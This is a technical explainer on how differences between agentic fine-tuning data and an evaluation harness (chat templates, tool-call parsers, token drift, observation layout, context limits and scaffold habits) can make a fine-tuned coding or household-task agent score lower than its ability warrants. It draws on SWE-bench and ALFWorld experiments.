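# Mismatch between agentic fine-tuning data and the evaluation harness

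## Agents, trajectories and evaluation harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. To have it repair software or operate a website, a developer must put it inside another program, called a *scaffold*. The scaffold sends the model the task. It then looks for a tool request in the model's output, runs the tool, and sends back the result, repeating these steps until the task ends. A model working inside a scaffold is an *agent*. *Agentic fine-tuning* is further training of a language model on such multi-step, tool-using runs, either by imitating recorded runs or by reinforcement learning.

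Companies fine-tune models on recorded runs to build better agents. Evaluators sometimes do it to estimate how good an agent someone could make from a given model. If the fine-tuned model fails most of the test tasks, it may lack the ability, or the test may use a different format from the recorded runs for listing tools, writing requests and showing results. In the second case, the model may fail tasks that it could have solved in the format it learned. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the model and scaffold send each other, most of which one small task can show.

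### One task from issue to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the code change that resolved it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents one of these tasks as a well-made example. The task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code uses the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and has to edit the code to fix the crash.

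The scaffold begins with a *message list*. Each message has a role and content. A system message holds standing instructions, and a user message holds the issue text. During the run, assistant messages hold the model's outputs and tool messages hold the results. A *tool schema* accompanies the list and gives the name, parameters and description of every available tool. For the SymPy task, it might contain a single tool, `bash`, whose one parameter, `command`, holds the shell command to run. Developers rarely write schemas by hand. Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains that they can pass an ordinary Python function to the widely used Transformers library, which derives the schema from the function's name, arguments and docstring.

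A model takes as input a single sequence of *tokens*, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text, and continues that sequence. The *chat template* is the rule that turns the message list and the tool schema into this sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each message begins and ends and whose it is. Chat templates follow no common standard. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two chat models derived from the same Mistral-7B model, one of which uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the other uses a role marker before every message. Many templates also end the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

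Now the model writes. A sensible first move is to look for the variable, and the output might contain this, between an opening and a closing tag:

`{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"command": "grep -n kern sympy/core/sympify.py"}}`

This is a *tool call*. It is still only text, so the surrounding code has to execute it. The exact format the model must use for a call is the *tool-call syntax*, which also differs between models. Some write tagged JSON, as above, while others write XML, a line of Python, or a shell command in a code block.

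The *parser* is the code that looks for a call in the output and extracts its name and arguments. *Tool Calling*, a page in the manual for the popular model-serving program vLLM, lists more than a dozen parsers, most of which each support a single model family. Whoever starts the server has to pick the right one, often together with a matching chat template. The *valid-call rate* is the share of attempted calls that the parser and the tool schema accept. It does not measure whether the calls were good choices. vLLM can even force well-formed calls by restricting which tokens the model may produce, but in that case its developers guarantee "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

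If the parser finds a call, the scaffold runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and returns an *observation*. This is usually the tool's output, perhaps with the middle cut to save space and a few words added around it. For the `grep` command, it would be the numbered lines that contain `kern`. The scaffold appends the call and the observation to the message list, the template renders the longer list, and the model reads all of it before writing its next call. The sequence therefore tends to grow with every round, and it must fit within the *context length*, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once.

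A *stopping rule* determines when a run ends. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a small scaffold that stops the run when the model submits its work or exceeds a limit. If an output has no readable call, the scaffold returns an error message and the loop continues.

The *scorer* then applies the agent's edits to the project and runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed; in the SymPy task, one asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. Others already pass on the old code and should still pass, which catches a fix that breaks something else. A task counts as resolved only if both sets pass, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Because the scorer checks only the final state of the code, an agent that misunderstood the bug and an agent whose calls all failed to parse both receive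 a zero.

A *trajectory* is the full record of such a run, with instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in order. The *evaluation harness* is the whole test set-up: the scaffold, model server, tasks, limits and scorer. Usage of "harness" varies, and Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, for example, uses it for the scaffold alone.

### From a recorded run to a training example

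A trajectory becomes a *demonstration* when somebody trains a model to imitate it. The usual recipe is to run a strong model in some scaffold on many tasks, keep the runs that succeeded, and train a weaker *starting model* on them. (Many papers call this the base model, even when it has already had instruction tuning.)

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) document one such collection in *DCAS*. They ran GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, inside Claude Code, a scaffold that Anthropic built around its own models. The tasks came from a pool of about 5,000 GitHub issues with no overlap with the later test set. The researchers logged all traffic between the scaffold and the model and kept only the runs whose final patch demonstrably resolved the issue, which left 576 trajectories. Splitting these by turn gave 36,259 training samples, about 63 per run. The filter checks only the outcome, so every run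 it keeps contains Claude Code's tool names, instructions and layout along with the successful repair.

Software then renders the recorded messages to tokens through a chat template. During training the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the recorded token more probable. It does this only for tokens that the model itself will have to produce. Write the rendered trajectory as $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the demonstrating model wrote the token $x_t$ and 0 if the token came from the instructions, the user or a tool. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, the loss is

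$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{\sum_{t} m_t}$$

NVIDIA's *Multi-Turn Agent (Tool-Calling) SFT with NeMo AutoModel* gives a short example in which 127 of 502 tokens count towards the loss. The other 375 remain in the input, because setting $m_t$ to 0 removes a token from the loss but the model still conditions on it. The model is therefore not trained to write observations, but it learns what to write after observations that look like those in the training data. Choosing the values of $m_t$ is separate from choosing the template, as Raschka points out, and a developer can get one right and the other wrong. If the loss excludes the marker that closes the assistant's turn, for example, the model gets no direct training in when to stop.

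In reinforcement learning, the model being trained acts in the scaffold itself instead of copying recorded outputs, and training makes the outputs of well-graded runs more probable. PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL* documents a set-up in which the model works through mini-swe-agent, hidden tests grade its patch, and the trainer receives the tokens and the grade.

### The scaffolds and benchmarks in common use

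*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold of the same name with purpose-made commands for editing files, moving around a repository and running tests. OpenHands is a larger open platform, and most open datasets of coding trajectories come from runs under it. Its agent component queries the model, executes tools and manages the context, according to OpenHands' *Agent*. mini-swe-agent, from the team behind SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and the bash shell as its only tool. Thangarajah and colleagues describe it as having no tool-calling interface, but its page on PyPI, the Python package index, states only that it does not need to use one. The scaffold's name therefore does not show which tool-call syntax a given run used. Claude Code and OpenCode both run in a terminal and include a planning phase before the agent changes any code. Claude Code is closed-source,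 while OpenCode is open-source and works with models from many providers.

SWE-bench Verified is the most important benchmark for coding agents. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and released 500 that passed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports material flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks, which OpenAI audited because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the tasks, and it stopped publishing scores on the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of absolute skill, but it is still of some use for comparing one model under two scaffolds, since a faulty test rejects the same repair under both.

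Terminal-Bench tests how well models operate in real command-line environments (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*). ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does household chores by typing short commands. MLE-Bench gives agents machine-learning competitions from the site Kaggle. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model writes the correct function call for a request, so it is the benchmark most relevant to the question of form.

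### Why evaluators fine-tune, and three readings of a low score

Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can download the model and train it further. A risk assessment therefore has to estimate what others could get the model to do with a certain amount of money, data and skill, which a test of the model as released doesn't measure. The direct way to make this estimate is to spend a comparable budget on improving the model and look at the result. OpenAI made a related point about scaffolds in 2024, saying that assessors should consider "potential external enhancements to a model" because outsiders keep building better scaffolds. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's best performance by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning.

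Jimenez and colleagues had already fine-tuned models for a similar purpose in the first SWE-bench paper. The open CodeLlama models could take in the benchmark's long inputs, but they did not follow the instructions and typically returned placeholders or unrelated code. The researchers trained two of them, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on pairs of issues and accepted repairs to "better evaluate the capabilities of these models". This was not agentic training, since the model read the issue and some files and wrote the whole patch in one go, but it is simple enough to show what a low score after fine-tuning could mean. There are at least three possible explanations for such a score, and how much an evaluator can infer from it about capability depends on which of them the evaluator can rule out.

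The model may lack the capability to work out repairs across a large codebase. Perhaps no affordable amount of training on issues and patches would teach a 13-billion-parameter model of that generation to do so.

The training may also have been inadequate. The researchers collected 19,000 pairs but trained on only about 10,000, because they left out every example longer than 30,000 tokens. To save memory, they updated only the attention layers, through a small set of added weights. A team with a larger budget might have done better with the same model. Agent data can also include incomplete conversations. NVIDIA warns that when the service behind a demonstrating model fails halfway through a conversation, the trace generator in its guide saves the fragment as if it were complete.

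The third reading is a *format mismatch*, meaning any difference in form between the training trajectories and the test that changes what the model reads or what the harness accepts from it. In training, the CodeLlama prompts contained the relevant code files. In the more realistic of the two test conditions, a keyword search chose the files. In almost half of the tasks, at a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search missed every file that the real repair had edited. The fine-tuned model therefore received a kind of prompt it had not been trained on. But a prompt without the right file is harder for any model, so a low score in that condition combines the effects of form and difficulty. Testing a model without this fine-tuning in both conditions can help separate them. Difficulty should lower both models' scores, and if the fine-tuned model loses a clearly larger share of its score, the extra loss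 points to the form of its training data.

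## How a difference in format becomes a failed task

Comparing the two models only makes sense if a fine-tuned model can score lower when the test's format changes but its difficulty doesn't. This can happen because of what fine-tuning fits.

### What training fits and what the test measures

Take an agent run just before step $i$, and let $h_i$ be its history: the task, the available tools, and every call and result so far, considered as content and not yet as text. The training code turns this history into tokens by some rule, $R_{\text{train}}$. With $y_i$ for the output that the demonstrating model wrote at that step, minimising the loss given earlier comes down to raising

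$$\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid R_{\text{train}}(h_i)\big)$$

The harness renders the history by its own rule, $R_{\text{test}}$. It then passes the model's output to a parser $P$, which returns either a tool call or nothing:

$$y_i \sim p_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid R_{\text{test}}(h_i)\big), \qquad a_i = P(y_i)$$

For the step to succeed, the output must contain an acceptable call, and the call must be a right action at that point. Let $v_i$ be the probability that the parser and the tool schema accept the output, and let $g_i$ be the probability that an accepted call is a right action. Then

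$$\Pr(\text{step } i \text{ succeeds}) = v_i \, g_i$$

If the harness accepts the format of 60% of a model's calls and half of those calls are right, the model succeeds at 30% of steps. A model whose calls are all accepted but are right only 30% of the time has the same success rate. The benchmark score does not distinguish the two, although the first model may be a much better programmer.

Both factors depend on $R_{\text{test}}$, but training raised the probability of good outputs only after inputs of the form $R_{\text{train}}(h_i)$. The loss doesn't directly constrain what the model writes when the same history is rendered differently. The model's behaviour in that case depends on how far the training generalises and on what the starting model could already do. Raschka points out that a model can still answer under a mismatched format, especially when the request is simple, so a fine-tuned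 model may chat normally in a harness where it can't complete a task.

Fine-tuning on one set of tools can disrupt a model's use of another. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained one model in stages: mathematics, search with a single tool, online-shop service with up to fifteen tools, and finally instruction following. The starting model had no structured tool use, so both tool-using stages began by having it imitate successful runs to learn the call format. The score on NQ, a question-answering benchmark that requires search, was 45.2 after the search stage. It fell to 14.6 after the shop stage, then rose to 33.5 after the instruction-following stage. That last stage included no search training, so much of the search ability had probably survived in the weights while the score was low. But the stages differed in much more than call format, so the experiment can't show how much of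 the drop came from format.

The rule $R$ has parts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, which describes a system for training agents inside existing scaffolds, write it as three functions applied in turn:

$$R(h) = \text{Tok}\big(\text{Template}(\text{Context}(h))\big)$$

The scaffold selects and arranges the messages, the chat template turns them into text, and the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The training code and the harness may differ at any of these steps. A mismatch can come from the chat template, the layout of observations, the amount of history the scaffold keeps, or the tool-call syntax the parser accepts. It can also come from the content of the history, since a scaffold with a planning step produces different histories from one without, even if both render them by the same rule.

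### One step in three syntaxes

Suppose that the agent working on the SymPy bug has found the variable `kern` and now has to view the file that contains it. In the XML style that vLLM documents for Qwen3 models, the call looks like this:

```
<function=view_file>
<parameter=path>sympy/core/sympify.py</parameter>
</function>
```

In the JSON style, it looks like this:

```
{"name": "view_file", "arguments": {"path": "sympy/core/sympify.py"}}
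```

Both of these sit between the same opening and closing tool-call tags. In the documentation for its Dynamo serving system, NVIDIA assigns Qwen3-Coder and Qwen2.5 to different parsers because Qwen3-Coder writes XML between the tags and Qwen2.5 writes JSON. As a shell block, the step is just the line `cat sympy/core/sympify.py` between two lines of three backticks. It needs no tool name because the shell is the only tool.

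EasyDeL, an open-source library for training and serving models, has a typical parser for the JSON form. It searches for the tags, reads the JSON inside them, and returns everything else as message text. The *SWE-agent*-style parser for shell blocks in *agenthub.SWE_agent.parser* takes the text between triple backticks as the command and treats the rest as commentary. Giving each parser each form of the call produces the following results.

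| Parser built for | XML-style call | JSON call | Shell block |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML in tags | Runs `view_file` | Finds the tags but no function inside them | Finds no tags |
| JSON in tags | Finds the tags, but the content is not JSON | Runs `view_file` | Finds no tags |
| Shell block | Finds no backticks | Finds no backticks | Runs `cat` |

Six of the nine combinations execute nothing, although the model chose the right file and the right action every time. mini-swe-agent sends back an error message and continues, but a scaffold that treats any output without a call as the final answer ends the run with the project unchanged. This failure is *silent* because it leaves no error in the log. Other parsers fail *loudly*, such as NVIDIA's `nat.agent.react_agent.output_parser`, which reads outputs with labelled thoughts and actions and raises exceptions such as "Invalid Format: Missing 'Action:'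 after 'Thought:'".

The sign of a silent failure is raw call markup in the assistant's messages with no tool result after it. Hamr's *Tool-Call Parsing*, the documentation of a small agent project, lists three possible causes: the wrong parser, a missing chat template, or a model that actually writes corrupted calls. Only the last is a fault in the model, and the fine-tuning data may have caused it.

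A call that nearly matches the expected format can do more damage than one that doesn't match at all, because the harness may count it as valid. Red Hat describes parsers that look for the label `arguments`, receive `parameters` instead, and pass on an empty set of values without raising an error. In the example, `view_file` would run with no path. Other parsers keep only the first of several calls in a response, or take argument values from the model's reasoning instead of from the call.

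Some parsers also repair the model's output. vllm-mlx documents one that converts argument types to fit the tool schema and closes calls that the model left unfinished. If the output stops after `sympy/core/sym`, this kind of repair could send the truncated path to the tool, which would report that no such file exists. In the log, the model would appear to be guessing at file names. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* warns that a parser that corrects broken JSON also hides the model's own errors. The valid-call rate therefore depends on both the model and the parser.

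A call to view a file is easy to format because its only argument is a short path. A call to edit a file has to carry several lines of code, and in JSON the model must escape every line break and quotation mark in that code. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives this overhead as the reason for introducing an XML-style format in which code needs no such escaping. A model fine-tuned on XML-style calls and tested on JSON might therefore pass every view and fail most edits, which an evaluator could easily mistake for an inability to write code.

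A syntax mismatch can occur even when the same scaffold is used to collect the training data and test the model. According to a write-up on DEV Community, SWE-agent uses native function calling for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and reads a command out of a triple-backtick block for all others. If that description is right, an open model fine-tuned on recordings of Claude in SWE-agent could learn to make function calls, then be tested in SWE-agent with the parser that reads triple-backtick blocks.

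In principle, the model could follow the harness's instructions, which usually describe the required syntax, but training on a single format makes this harder. The Qwen Team argues that such training often causes models to overfit to one output structure. In its test, the strong open model GLM-4.7 followed one scaffold's call format in every case but never followed another's.

### The chat template

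A harness with the right parser can still format the conversation with the wrong template. This mismatch rarely raises an error, because any sequence of tokens is valid input to a language model.

Raschka describes the symptoms of errors in different parts of the template. With wrong role markers, the model may answer in the wrong role or repeat someone else's turn. With a wrong end-of-turn token, it may stop early or continue into the next speaker's turn. In an agent run, the next speaker is often the tool, so a model that fails to stop after its `view_file` call can invent the file's contents and reason from them. If the assistant-start marker is missing, the model continues the user's text, as described earlier. Duplicated tokens are harder to see. Software that renders the template to text and then tokenizes it separately may add a second beginning-of-sequence token, and the decoded prompt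 will look almost the same as before.

Tool definitions are also part of the template. The Qwen Team collected 21 templates from models and scaffolds, some of which list the tools in JSON and others in XML, plain text or TypeScript. The conventions can change within a model family. In the team's list, DeepSeek-V3 has JSON definitions, V3.1 has plain text, and V3.2 has JSON again but with a different call syntax. Fine-tuning a new release with the previous release's template trains the model on definitions that the harness will never use.

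The same checkpoint can be used with different templates. vLLM offers several for the same Llama model, while Hugging Face's library has one. Microsoft warns in its Agent Lightning documentation that different serving frameworks can turn identical requests into substantially different tokens. An evaluator who trains with one framework and serves with another can therefore introduce a mismatch without changing any messages.

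### When the same conversation becomes different tokens

Even when training and test share the template and the tokenizer, the tokens in the model's input can differ from those it produced earlier. This happens because most scaffolds store the conversation as messages and retokenize all of it before each call.

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several ways of spelling the same string. The encoder always picks one of them by a fixed procedure. The model generates one token at a time and can produce any of them. In an example from He and colleagues, a model writes the word "having" as the two tokens `h` and `aving`, the server decodes them to text, and the next rendering encodes that text as `hav` and `ing`. Writing enc for encoding and dec for decoding, the problem is that for some token sequences $a$

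$$\text{enc}(\text{dec}(a)) \neq a$$

The text is the same but the token IDs differ, which *T1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for terminal agents, defines as token drift.

Tool calls add a second source of change. If the model writes the JSON call for `view_file` without any spaces, the parser turns it into a data object, and on the next turn the template may write that object back out with a space after every colon and comma. According to Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), argument order and the capitalization of `false` may also change. These changes alter even the text, though a person reading the transcript would hardly notice them.

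The template can also rewrite earlier turns when a new message arrives. Hugging Face tested templates from 19 model families, and in 18 of them adding a tool result left the earlier tokens unchanged. Qwen3's template failed because it puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call only while that call is in the last assistant turn. When the tool result arrives, the template no longer treats that turn as the last one and omits the block from the history. A one-line change to the template fixes this.

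Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often pure token drift occurs. They had four models answer 256 prompts eight times each in three settings, one with addition problems and two with school mathematics problems, and compared the sampled tokens with the re-encoded text. At most 5.2% of the answers and 0.08% of the tokens changed in any setting. Changes to the text were much more common in cases they constructed by hand. Re-applying a template altered the text in 4 of 6 conversations, and parsing and rewriting a tool call altered it in 9 of 9. These cases don't show how often the text changes in real agent runs, but they suggest that tool calls are the main source of the problem.

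The mismatch has its most direct effect in reinforcement learning. If the trainer receives text and encodes it again, it adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model never sampled. When Dong and Qin deliberately split about one token in 25, the update changed 0.556 times as much as it did when they replaced the whole batch of training data. The effect on the finished model is less clear. In 18 pairs of training runs, one run used the original tokens and the other had a tenth of its tokens split. The run on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average advantage across all pairs was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Both experiments split tokens far more often than happens naturally.

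At test time, the model reads a slightly altered record of its own actions. Token drift alone is probably a minor cause of failure, since it affects few tokens, and Dong and Qin cite earlier work that found models largely robust to unusual tokenizations of their input. Rewritten calls and missing reasoning blocks are more plausible causes because they recur at every step of a long run, often where the model has to produce its next call.

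Engineers disagree about the remedy during training. Hugging Face's rule is never to re-encode decoded text, but to keep the sampled tokens in a buffer and append only the new tool results. LMSYS (2026) calls this principle token-in-token-out. It is harder to apply when an existing scaffold builds the prompts. *Polar* (2026), which describes a system for training in arbitrary scaffolds, says this is partly because model servers may return text or parsed calls instead of the original tokens. vLLM now has an option that returns the tokens as well. He et al. object that if the scaffold showed the model a re-tokenized history during the run, putting the original tokens back creates a prompt that the model never received. They join consecutive calls into one training sequence only where the tokens match exactly, and otherwise start a new sequence.

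### What the model sees after an action

After `view_file` runs, the scaffold has to present the result to the model, which also reads the formatting around it. In Hugging Face's example with Qwen2.5, a calculator returns the single character "4", which is rendered as 18 tokens. One token is the answer, and the rest open a user turn, mark the start and end of the tool response, close the turn and open the assistant's. A model fine-tuned on such observations has learned to act after seeing this format, but another scaffold may insert the same "4" as bare text or add an exit code and a line of advice.

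Layout matters more with longer results. One scaffold might show the SymPy file with a number before every line, while another prints the plain text. If the demonstrations had line numbers and the agent edited by line number, the fine-tuned model may still write a line number in a harness with plain text, but it has to guess the value. If the guess is wrong, the edit still parses, so the tool changes the wrong part of the file without reporting an error. If instead the demonstrations had plain text and the harness shows line numbers, a model that learned to copy a passage exactly before replacing it might copy the numbers too. The edit tool would then find no matching text and return an error.

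Truncation causes similar trouble. If the scaffold cuts the middle out of long outputs, and the definition of `kernS` is in that part, the agent has to request the missing lines. A model whose demonstrations contained only complete files has not practiced this, and may start editing without having seen the definition.

These mismatches mostly lower $g_i$ and leave $v_i$ unchanged. The log contains well-formed calls with poor content, just as it would for a weak model, so the mismatches can't be detected from the valid-call rate.

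### Context length and retained history

A test run can exceed the length of the training examples, the model server's length limit, or both. A model fine-tuned on trajectories of up to 30,000 tokens has had no agentic training on what to do at token 80,000, even if the server accepts inputs of that length. The run will probably go well at first and deteriorate late, with no error when it passes 30,000 tokens.

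The effect of the server's limit is easier to see when it cuts off an output in the middle of a call. Hugging Face describes how the parser then finds an incomplete block and executes nothing. If the harness records why generation stopped, the record will show that the limit was the cause. Without that record, the model appears to have stopped before finishing the call on its own.

Long trajectories can also be cut apart in training. Fixed-length training sequences are usually filled by joining all documents end to end and cutting the result at regular intervals. The Qwen Team found that this split 30.2% of its documents. Agent trajectories are especially vulnerable because the tool definitions and required call format normally appear only at the beginning, so every later piece contains calls without the rules they follow. When the team instead split only documents that exceeded the model's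 input length, the average share of empty patches in a bug-fixing test fell from 38.9% to 25.0%. This supports keeping documents whole, but the test involved no tool calls, so it does not show that missing tool definitions caused the harm.

Scaffolds also remove material during a run. Coding agents such as Claude Code replace old turns with a summary when they near the context limit, and Z.ai's reasoning models have a setting that deletes their reasoning from every turn but the last. Summaries, helper agents and re-tokenization split the coding runs that He and colleagues used for training into an average of 2.4 pieces, and only 36% of the runs remained a single continuous sequence. A model trained on full histories may rely on a file it viewed twenty steps earlier, even though the scaffold has since removed the file's contents from the context. It may then view the file again, lose it again,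 and repeat this until it runs out of steps. Nothing in such a run counts as an error, though repeated identical calls are a useful sign of the problem. Removing single messages can also leave a reply without the message it answered.

### The habits of the collecting scaffold

The remaining differences are in the sequence of steps. Claude Code has a planning phase, so demonstrations collected in it tend to contain a plan before the first edit. If the test scaffold has no planning phase, the fine-tuned model reaches its first edit with a history unlike those in its training data, even if the template, parser and observations all match. It may call a planning tool that the harness doesn't offer, which causes a visible tool schema error. Or it may start editing without the kind of plan that guided its edits in training, and in the log it will appear to act too early.

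The order of work can also conflict with the harness. In the demonstrations, the agent might always reproduce the bug, view the code, edit it and then run the tests. If the evaluation environment cannot run the project's tests, the model has to depart from the only routine it has practised. A habit can be part of skill and worth training. It counts as a mismatch only when its value depended on something provided by the scaffold used to collect the data.

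Scaffolds also differ in how a run ends. Some provide a submission tool, some wait for a particular shell command, and others treat a plain message as the end. A model that learned to finish with a plain message can complete the repair in a harness that requires submission and then fail to submit it. The log would show a correct edit followed by closing remarks repeated until the step limit. Whether the scorer still collects the edit depends on the harness. vLLM's `required` option can make this worse. It guarantees well-formed calls, but it also requires every response to contain at least one, so the model can no longer end with a plain message.

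The Qwen Team discards trajectories without a termination signal. The remaining trajectories end more consistently, but still in whatever form was required by the scaffold that collected them.

### From one bad step to a failed run

A small error rate per step can lead to a high failure rate per task. If one invalid call ends the run, and each call is valid with probability $v$ independently of the others, then a run of $n$ steps finishes with probability $v^n$.

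| Steps | 95% valid | 99% valid | 99.9% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 63 | 4% | 53% | 94% |
| 130 | 0.1% | 27% | 88% |

The longer runs are realistic. The Claude Code demonstrations described earlier averaged about 63 turns, and the Qwen Team reports that its model's average rose from 50 to 130 turns during reinforcement learning. A model with an excellent valid-call rate in a single-call test can therefore still fail most long tasks because of an invalid call, before its skill at repairing code has much influence on the result.

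Most scaffolds do not stop at the first invalid call. Let $w$ be the probability that the model writes a valid call after it has seen the error message, and suppose that the scaffold allows one retry per step. The probability of finishing becomes

$$\big(v + (1 - v)\,w\big)^n$$

If a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, so that $w = v = 0.95$, a 30-step run finishes 93% of the time instead of 21%. With $w = 0.5$ the figure is 47%, and with $w = 0.2$ it is 29%. The benefit of a retry depends on how well the model recovers from its errors, which the valid-call rate on first attempts does not measure.

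In a mismatched harness, $w$ is probably lower than $v$ for three reasons. First, the error message may be unfamiliar to the model. The Qwen Team filters malformed calls out of its demonstrations and reports fewer invalid calls and retries as a result, but a dataset cleaned this way has few examples of an agent reading a parser error and correcting itself. Second, the rejected call stays in the history, where the model can copy it in the next attempt. Third, and most importantly, the cause of the error usually persists. A model that writes XML because all its demonstrations did will probably write XML again when a JSON parser returns "no tool call found".

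For the same reason, errors cluster in some runs or in some kinds of action, and then $v^n$ can be too low or too high. An evaluator therefore needs to know where the invalid calls occur as well as how many there are. Suppose half of the runs never produce an invalid call, while in the other half each call fails with probability 10%. The average valid-call rate is 95%, as in the first column of the table, but about 52% of 30-step runs finish without retries, more than $v^n$ predicts, because all of the clean runs finish and about 4% of the others do. If instead every edit fails and every view succeeds, the average could still be high, but no task that requires an edit would succeed.

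Retries also use up steps and context. If half of all calls are invalid, a run needs 60 attempts on average to make 30 valid calls, and each failed attempt adds its text and an error message to the context. A run can therefore recover from every format error and still hit the step or context limit before it completes the repair.

A call that parses with the wrong content does not trigger a retry. If the parser drops the path from `view_file` and the tool responds by listing the current directory, the harness records a valid call and a normal result. The model then plans its next step without the file it had correctly asked to see.

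## Experiments that change the interface after training

These mechanisms explain how a difference in format could lower a score, but not by how much. To measure the effect, researchers can train a model in one interface, change only the interface, and test the model on the same tasks in both, along with its starting model. With $S$ for the success rate, $A$ for the training interface and $B$ for the new one, the loss that comes from having trained in $A$ is

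$$\big(S_{\text{tuned}}(A) - S_{\text{tuned}}(B)\big) - \big(S_{\text{start}}(A) - S_{\text{start}}(B)\big)$$

### Three tool schemas for the same chores

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, measured all four terms on ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. They turned its commands into tool calls and trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on 3,553 tasks. They then tested the models on 274 others. Going to a drawer takes a different call in each of their three tool schemas:

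```
v1.0   Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
v1.1   NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
v2.0   ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The models trained only in v1.0, which has 13 tools. Version 1.1 renames the tools and their parameters. Version 2.0 also merges the 13 tools into 5, so the model has to make part of its choice of action in an argument. The system prompt always describes the current schema, so the model has the information it needs to write a correct call. A call in any other form only returns "Invalid tool format".

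Kim and colleagues also built three scaffolds. The sparse one describes each tool in one line and shows the model only the raw observation. At each step, the middle one also lists the tools that would work. The rich one keeps this list, states what the agent is carrying, and explains each tool's preconditions at length.

They used two training algorithms. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and makes the outputs of the better attempts more probable, giving every step of an attempt equal credit. GiGPO also compares individual steps that different attempts took from the same situation. The 7B model had the following success rates (%), averaged over three random seeds.

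| Scaffold | Training in v1.0 | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | None | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Sparse | GRPO | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| Sparse | GiGPO | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| Middle | None | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| Middle | GRPO | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| Middle | GiGPO | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| Rich | None | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Rich | GRPO | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| Rich | GiGPO | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

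The worst case is GRPO with the sparse scaffold. The trained model solved more than half of the tasks in v1.0 but lost 52.9 points when the schema changed to v2.0. The starting model gained 6.1 points from the same change, so the formula gives a loss of 59 points. An evaluator who tested only in v2.0 would have seen the score fall from 13.5 to 2.7 and concluded that training had made the model worse.

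The starting models never scored lower in v2.0 than in v1.0, at either size or in any scaffold. This gives no sign that v2.0 is inherently harder, although their scores are too low to show much about the difficulty of a task's later steps. All twelve trained models scored lower in v2.0, but ten still beat their starting model, so most kept part of their gain from training.

Renaming alone had little effect on the 7B model, but it lowered the score of the 3B model trained with GRPO in the sparse scaffold from 56.0 to 19.7. More information in the scaffold generally reduced the drop, though not consistently. The 7B model trained with GRPO dropped less in the middle scaffold than in the rich one, and with GiGPO the middle scaffold barely helped.

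### Malformed and inadmissible calls

The GiGPO-trained 7B model scored 33.2 in v2.0 with the sparse scaffold, which might mean its skill at the chores did not carry over. To check, Kim and colleagues sorted its calls into three groups. Malformed calls name a tool or an argument that doesn't exist. Inadmissible calls have the right form but can't work at that moment, such as taking a cup from a closed cupboard. All other calls take effect.

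The models' calls were malformed 81.2% of the time with the sparse scaffold and 75.1% with the middle scaffold, even though the middle scaffold listed the available tools at every step. Where the schema required `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")`, the models wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")` or `navigate_to("countertop 1")`. For the dining table, one wrote `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`. None of these calls matches the training format either, so the models were not simply repeating it, though the intended action is obvious in each case. A third of the tasks still succeeded, probably because a malformed call uses only one turn and a run can have as many as 50.

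In the rich scaffold, 95.7% of the calls were valid, but 34.9% of these were inadmissible, so about 62% of all calls took effect. Success fell from 86.9% in v1.0 to 69.6%. The model's planning was good enough for the v1.0 result, but this case is harder to diagnose because the valid-call rate suggests that the model had adapted to the new schema. An evaluator might therefore attribute the remaining failures to poor planning.

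The failures were also uneven across task types. Success on heating tasks fell from 76.1 to 22.2, while success on cleaning tasks rose from 92.5 to 94.8, even though v2.0 handles both through the same merged tool. Renaming alone had left heating at 75.2. A general weakness in planning is unlikely to produce this pattern. Determining how many of the inadmissible calls the new schema caused would require comparing their share with the share in v1.0.

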